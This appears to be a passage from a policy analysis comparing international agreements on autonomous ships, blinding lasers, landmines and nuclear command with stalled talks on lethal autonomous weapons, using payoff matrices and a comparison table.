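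A humanitarian campaign can also change the payoffs themselves, by attaching a stigma to a weapon. In the original arms matrix, a state gains 1 by arming, whatever its rival does. Suppose the stigma lowers a state's payoff by 1.5 if it arms first, through damage to its reputation and lost help from allies, but by only 0.5 if it arms after a rival, because people find that easier to excuse. Gallup's figures suggest that many Americans would see it that way. Arming alone is then worth 2.5 instead of 4, and mutual arming 1.5 instead of 2. Each state now does best to hold back if the other does and to arm if the other arms, so the stigma has turned a Prisoner's Dilemma into an assurance game.

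A stigma that falls mainly on whoever adopts autonomous weapons first is useful only while few states have them, because each army that adopts them will give the next a better excuse to do the same. Activists told ABC News that armed drones able to strike targets independently had appeared in some conflict zones but were not yet in widespread use.

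## Ships, laser weapons, landmines and nuclear command

Driverless vehicles and LAWS differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered, but four more cases help separate the factors. Cargo ships and naval drones use much the same technology for different purposes. The major powers banned blinding lasers by consensus in the CCW. Other states banned landmines without the major powers, and five of those states have since left the treaty. China and the United States, which agree on little else about military AI, have both said that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

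### Autonomous cargo ships

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, adopted a safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, a month before WP.29 adopted the ADS rules. According to IMO (2026), the code covers large cargo ships that trade internationally, whether they navigate by themselves or are steered by people in a control room on shore. A ship can qualify even with some crew on board.

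Suppose a company wants to run a crewless container ship between two countries. Under the IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, the company first describes the ship's operational envelope, meaning what the ship can and cannot do. Its engineers also choose fallback states, such as anchoring or holding position, which the ship enters if it can no longer stay within that envelope, for example because its connection to shore fails in a storm. The country where the ship is registered assesses the risks, tests the ship and its link to the control room, and issues a certificate.

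This is close to the method of the ADS rules, but the code also requires human oversight and control. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds this requirement hard to reconcile with the code's definition of "autonomous" as acting without human intervention. A person could supervise a ship without making each steering decision, but the code leaves unclear how much supervision is enough.

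The code took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. IMO wants governments to report their experience with it before a mandatory version replaces it. The committee that adopted the code ran out of time to plan this trial phase and put it on the agenda for December 2026. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) gives target dates of 1 July 2030 for adopting the mandatory code and 1 January 2032 for its entry into force. Several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and preferred 2036, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*. The committee kept its target but accepted that it might have to reconsider it.

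The mandatory code would probably become a new chapter of SOLAS, the main treaty on safety at sea. Two-thirds of the SOLAS parties present and voting can adopt such an amendment. It then takes effect unless objections come from more than a third of all parties, or from parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The planned dates for adoption and entry into force are 18 months apart, the shortest interval the treaty allows (a year for objections, then six months before entry into force). As under the 1958 Agreement, a government that does not object would be bound.

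Rival governments all worked on the code. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) describes the United States as a leader in the talks since 2018. China drafted the certificate forms, and Russia suggested clearer wording and reported on autonomous ships already sailing under its flag. They shared an interest similar to that of the car-exporting countries, because a ship approved only by its own country is of little use if foreign ports turn it away.

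Data collection is a problem for autonomous ships as well as road vehicles. Friedman points out that an autonomous ship's sensors might unintentionally record sensitive information along a foreign coast. Ships have a right of "innocent passage" through other countries' coastal waters, but passage is not innocent if the ship collects information that harms the coastal state's security. The code deals mainly with threats to the ship's systems, such as hacking, and much less with threats those systems might pose to others.

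### Uncrewed naval vessels

The code does not apply to warships or other government ships on non-commercial service, and states have no equivalent agreement for uncrewed naval vessels. The international collision regulations apply to naval vessels, and IHL applies to their attacks, but governments disagree about whether an uncrewed vessel can be a warship.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a warship, among other things, to be "manned by a crew which is under regular armed forces discipline". *From technology to law* argues that this requires people on board, so a fully uncrewed vessel is a weapon, not a warship. A US Navy handbook says instead that an officer and crew may operate a warship remotely. Marine Technology News reports that the British defence ministry also favours a flexible reading, because the drafters took crews for granted and were trying to distinguish navies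 from privateers. Ukraine usually calls its own sea drones weapons, and there is no public evidence that it has registered them as ships.

Whether a drone counts as a warship matters because warships are immune from other states' jurisdiction. In December 2016 a Chinese naval ship took an American underwater drone out of the sea near the Philippines. The United States called the drone a sovereign vessel and demanded it back, and China returned it five days later. If both governments had agreed beforehand on the drone's legal status, the Chinese crew would at least have known whether they could lawfully take it.

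A more dangerous problem is deciding how close an uncrewed boat may come to a warship before the warship fires. On 15 June 2026 a small solar-powered boat belonging to an American company came within several hundred metres of a Chinese destroyer off the Philippines. The destroyer changed course and did not shoot. In *Chinese Destroyer’s Encounter With U.S. Drone Boat Highlights Future Rules Of Engagement*, Altman and Rogoway (2026) note that Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats, and that the United States first used armed ones in combat on 12 July, against Iran. A captain may be unable to tell a survey boat from one carrying explosives, and may fire more readily because the boat has no crew to kill.

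Existing agreements can fail to cover incidents involving uncrewed aircraft. In March 2023 a Russian fighter jet dumped fuel in front of an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. According to War on the Rocks' *Uncrewed but Confident*, this would have violated the two countries' agreement on incidents at sea if the American aircraft had been crewed.

Rival navies reached that agreement on rules of behaviour for crewed ships in 1972, during the Cold War, and they may be able to reach another. Breaking Defense describes a wargame whose participants concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its uncrewed vessels even if China refused to. On this view, a navy benefits from making its own vessels predictable whatever its rival does.

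Cargo ships and naval vessels can use the same navigation software, so the technology cannot explain why only cargo ships have a common code. But the comparison is limited because SOLAS has always excluded warships, crewed or uncrewed, and nobody asked IMO to write rules for navies. The lack of a naval code is therefore not the result of a failed negotiation like the one in November.

### The ban on blinding lasers

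On 13 October 1995, at a review conference in Vienna, the CCW's members adopted Protocol IV, which bans laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. Supporters of a treaty on LAWS often cite it because states agreed to it by consensus under the same convention, before armies had used the weapon in battle.

Governments took nine years to agree on a ban on blinding laser weapons. When Sweden and Switzerland first proposed restrictions in 1986, most governments thought such lasers were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). Doswald-Beck worked for the ICRC, which held four meetings of doctors, soldiers and lawyers to establish what the weapons would do. By January 1995, 25 countries had spoken in favour of a protocol, and only the United States opposed having one at all. Its delegate said that the difficulties for legitimate military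 lasers would "outweigh any arguable humanitarian benefits", according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*.

Two new products helped change this. At an arms fair in spring 1995, the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could injure an enemy's eyes. The US Army was about to buy a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away. Governments that had ignored the subject realised the weapons would soon spread. Human Rights Watch published details of the American programmes in May, and 51 members of Congress signed a letter supporting a ban in July. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference, the US defence secretary, William Perry, announced the United States would support one. China had not said whether it wanted a protocol, but it agreed to negotiate once the conference began.

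The ban covers a laser weapon only if its makers specifically designed it to blind people permanently, either as its sole combat function or as one of several. Including weapons with several functions was important because the French delegation took "specifically" to mean "exclusively", which would have let a manufacturer escape the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if these sometimes blind someone by accident. Britain and the United States worried that soldiers who used such lasers might face war crimes charges, so the protocol requires states, not individual soldiers, to take precautions.

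Armed forces gave up little by accepting this. Lasers that dazzle only temporarily could often do the same job. Britain had already withdrawn the only blinding laser known to have been deployed, a device on its warships in the early 1980s. The richer armies could also foresee losing their lead. According to Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption*, experts had estimated in 1991 that the lead would last 20 or 30 years at most, which helped persuade militaries that they would be better off if nobody had the weapons than if everybody did. Since there was also little to gain from arming alone, states were in an assurance game.

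The difficulty of verification weakened the protocol's ban but did not prevent it. Ten states wanted to ban production, but four objected that this would require verification measures and that there was no time to negotiate them. The protocol therefore prohibits use and transfer but not production or stockpiling, and it has no inspections.

States then went further than the protocol required. It seems to allow lasers aimed at optical equipment, which is how the US Army had described its rifle laser. The Pentagon still cancelled the weapon, in the same month as the conference, and Norinco appears to have taken its own product off the market.

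The Vienna conference also provides a cleaner comparison than cars and weapons do. Its main task was to tighten the CCW's rules on landmines, but those negotiations broke down. In the same three weeks and under the same consensus rule, the same governments reached agreement on blinding lasers. Armies had relied on mines for decades and owned millions of them, while hardly any had a blinding laser. The two talks differed in other ways too, since mines were a larger and more complicated subject, but the consensus rule cannot explain the different results.

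### Are lasers a precedent for LAWS?

Human Rights Watch argued in 2015 that the protocol on blinding lasers was a good model for a ban on autonomous weapons, because both weapons could spread to armed groups, both were of doubtful legality, and opponents of each ban feared it would restrict useful technology. Crootof (2015) replied in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* with a list of 12 features that make a weapons ban more likely to succeed. Only one, pressure from campaigners, clearly favoured a ban on autonomous weapons. These weapons were already in use, they could do things that no human operator could, violations would be hard to detect, and nobody agreed on which systems a ban would cover.

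The list comes from reading the history of weapons bans, not from a statistical test, and some of its items overlap. But events since 2015 have mostly strengthened Crootof's argument. AI guidance has proved useful in Ukraine, and states did not agree on even a provisional definition until September 2026. Human Rights Watch had already answered that a weapon capable of transforming war needs a ban more urgently than a minor one. That may be true, but it gives the strongest military powers no additional reason to accept a ban.

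A LAWS protocol could be written in the same way. It would ban weapons specifically designed, as one of their combat functions, to select and attack people without human intervention. Armies could keep autonomous defences against missiles, but the two-mode drone discussed earlier under verification would be illegal if its automatic mode could target soldiers. This rule would be clear enough, and close to what the ICRC has proposed. The obstacle is that some armies now want drones that can find soldiers by themselves, whereas few wanted lasers that could only blind them.

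The laser talks are a better precedent for how a government's position can change. The United States went from the only opponent of a protocol to a supporter of one in less than eight months, under the same president. A Pentagon review, pressure from Congress and a rival's product on sale at an arms fair all came in between. The positions that governments took on LAWS in November 2026 may also change, though probably only if the military powers decide that they have more to fear than to gain from the weapons.

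### The landmine treaty and the states that left it

In May 1996 the CCW's members agreed on stricter rules for landmines, but not on a ban. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate outside the convention, and they signed the Ottawa Convention in December 1997. It had 166 parties in 2025 and prohibits the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on or touches them. China, Russia and the United States never joined, and the American government argued that it needed mines to defend South Korea.

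The treaty may still have influenced the United States. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that the country produced no new mines, used them only once (in Afghanistan in 2002) and gave the prohibited kind to no one until Ukraine in 2024. One explanation is stigma, and another is that the United States was mostly fighting insurgents abroad, where minefields would have been of little use. In December 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cancelled the previous administration's limits on where American forces could use mines.

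By then, five treaty members bordering Russia were leaving. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice on 27 June 2025 and left on 27 December. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left in January 2026, and Poland gave notice on 20 August and left in February. All five cited the increased military danger from Russia, according to Reuters' *Finland notifies UN of withdrawal from landmine ban treaty* (2025). Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs' *Finland presented the instrument of withdrawal from the Ottawa Anti-Personnel Landmines Convention* (2025) attributes the decision to the country's defence needs in a "deteriorated security environment". Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again.

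Ukraine had the strongest reason to leave the landmine convention but could not, because it does not let a state withdraw while at war. In July 2025 Ukraine announced it was suspending the convention instead. The other parties replied in December that the convention does not allow suspension. They were right about the law, but they could not make a country under invasion comply.

These withdrawals are unusually good evidence about payoffs because so little else changed. The treaty's text, inspections and voting rules were the same in 2025 as in 2012, when Finland and Poland joined. But war with Russia, which was free to use mines, had become more likely, and Russian minefields had helped to stop a Ukrainian offensive in 2023, which was new evidence of how well mines work.

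A threat does not automatically lead a state to withdraw, though. Russia first attacked Ukraine in 2014 and launched its full invasion in 2022, and the five states stayed in the treaty for another three years. Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, decided to remain a party. Its border with Russia is much shorter than Finland's (about 200 km, compared with more than 1,300 km), but the Norwegian government also argued that leaving would weaken the stigma on mines.

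So far the departures have not set off a chain reaction. About 97% of the parties remain, and most are far from Russia. It probably helps that mines are mainly defensive, since a minefield inside Finland does not threaten Moscow. A state that left a treaty on LAWS to build long-range swarms would alarm its neighbours much more.

The withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention are a discouraging precedent for a LAWS treaty without Russia. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all left the convention, had abstained on the General Assembly's 2024 resolution on LAWS, so some of them might never join such a treaty. A right to leave at six months' notice could reassure them, but a rival would then have to allow for the possibility of their leaving in a crisis, with the software for autonomous operation ready to install.

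### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. They did not sign a joint document, but each government included the point in its own published account of the meeting. The agreement is a political commitment with no legal force, definitions or inspections, and either government could drop it without notice.

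The two countries agreed because both fear an accidental nuclear war. In September 1983, sunlight caused a Soviet early-warning system to report that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. A machine with authority to retaliate might have started a war that neither side wanted. Even a small yearly risk adds up. If an automatic system had a 0.1% chance each year of launching by mistake, the chance over 30 years would be about 3%.

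A country faces this risk from its own system whatever its rival does. Most governments therefore do best to keep humans in control even without a promise from the other side, which makes the agreement shallow in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's terms.

The Lima agreement to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons has some substance, because automatic retaliation has a military use. A government that fears an attack could kill its leaders before they can give orders may want a system that strikes back without them. The Soviet Union built one in the 1980s, known as Perimeter, although most accounts say that officers in a bunker still had to make the final decision. China has far fewer warheads than the United States and might have more reason to fear such an attack. Britain, France and the United States had already promised in 2022 to keep humans in control, and American officials had publicly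 urged China and Russia to do the same. The United States therefore learned something from China's agreement in Lima that it could not have taken for granted.

The commitment covers only the decision to use the weapons. AI could still interpret the satellite data, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might have little choice but to trust it. Petrov could overrule his system partly because he had time to doubt it and partly because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles. A leader who sees only a summary written by software may not have a similar reason to doubt it.

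In December 2024 the US Congress wrote a similar principle into its annual defence law, declaring that AI should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's nuclear orders. The two governments have not developed their statement into a treaty. In November 2025 the United States and Russia opposed two UN resolutions on military AI, one of which was about the risks of AI in nuclear command. A government may accept a principle for itself but not want other states to interpret it, especially non-nuclear states that want that government to give up its nuclear weapons.

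### Six cases and five factors

The table compares these four cases with driverless vehicles and LAWS. The ratings are judgements, and someone else might reasonably change several of them.

| Case and result | Shared loss without agreement | Military value of what states would give up | Ease of checking | Decision rule | Strength of obligation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless vehicles (2026): two regulations | Moderate: duplicated costs and less evidence on safety | Very low | High | Large majority for one text, consensus for the other | Binding with an opt-out, or a duty to consider adoption |
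| LAWS (2026): no mandate for a treaty | Possibly very high: accidental war and the cost of an arms race | High | Low | Consensus | None yet |
| Autonomous cargo ships (2026): a voluntary code | Moderate: foreign ports may refuse ships | Very low | High | Two-thirds majority for the planned mandatory code | Voluntary until at least 2032 |
| Blinding lasers (1995): a ban on use and transfer | Moderate: cheap weapons would spread to everyone | Low | Low, with no inspections | Consensus | Binding on states that join |
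| Landmines (1997): a ban without the largest powers | Moderate: harm to civilians long after wars end | Medium, and higher near Russia | Medium: mines are easier to find in the ground than in storage | Agreement among willing states | Binding, with six months' notice to leave |
| Nuclear command (2024): a shared statement | Very high: accidental nuclear war | Low for most governments | Very low | Agreement between two leaders | Political only |

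Several explanations for why states do or don't agree are insufficient on their own. States used consensus to agree on blinding lasers and the global vehicle regulation, so requiring it does not always prevent agreement. Agreement does not always depend on verification, since the laser protocol and the nuclear statement have none. It is also not limited to weak obligations, since the bans on lasers and landmines are binding, while most governments at the 2026 summit in A Coruña declined to endorse a non-binding text on military AI. The United States and China agreed on cars, cargo ships and nuclear command despite their rivalry. A large shared loss is not enough by itself, since an accidental war between swarms would be a disaster for both sides and they have still not agreed on limits.

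Military value best fits the cases in the table. In every case where the major powers agreed, they gave up little that their armed forces wanted. The landmine ban is a partial exception, but the largest powers stayed out of it, and the five states that left did so when mines became more valuable to them. But low military value is not enough to produce agreement, since countries still use different designs for electrical plugs, which have no military value.

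This pattern could still be a coincidence. Suppose a researcher rated the six cases as high or low on five meaningless factors by tossing a coin. Five of the cases ended in some kind of agreement and one did not. Each factor would have a 1 in 32 chance of separating that one case from the rest, so the chance that at least one factor would do so is

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{31}{32}\right)^5 \approx 15\%$$

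The real ratings are also less independent than coin tosses. Anyone who rates the military value of landmines already knows which states banned them, and may choose "medium" because it fits the outcome. Armies tend to hide the weapons they value most, so high military value and poor verification often occur together, as they do for LAWS. The resulting agreements also differ, ranging from a single sentence to a code with 24 chapters.

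The choice of cases is a bigger problem. These six were chosen because each separates some factors from others. All but one produced an agreement, which is surely a much higher success rate than proposals for international rules have in general. A fairer test would start with a list of proposals, including those no forum ever took up, and ask people who did not know the results to rate them.
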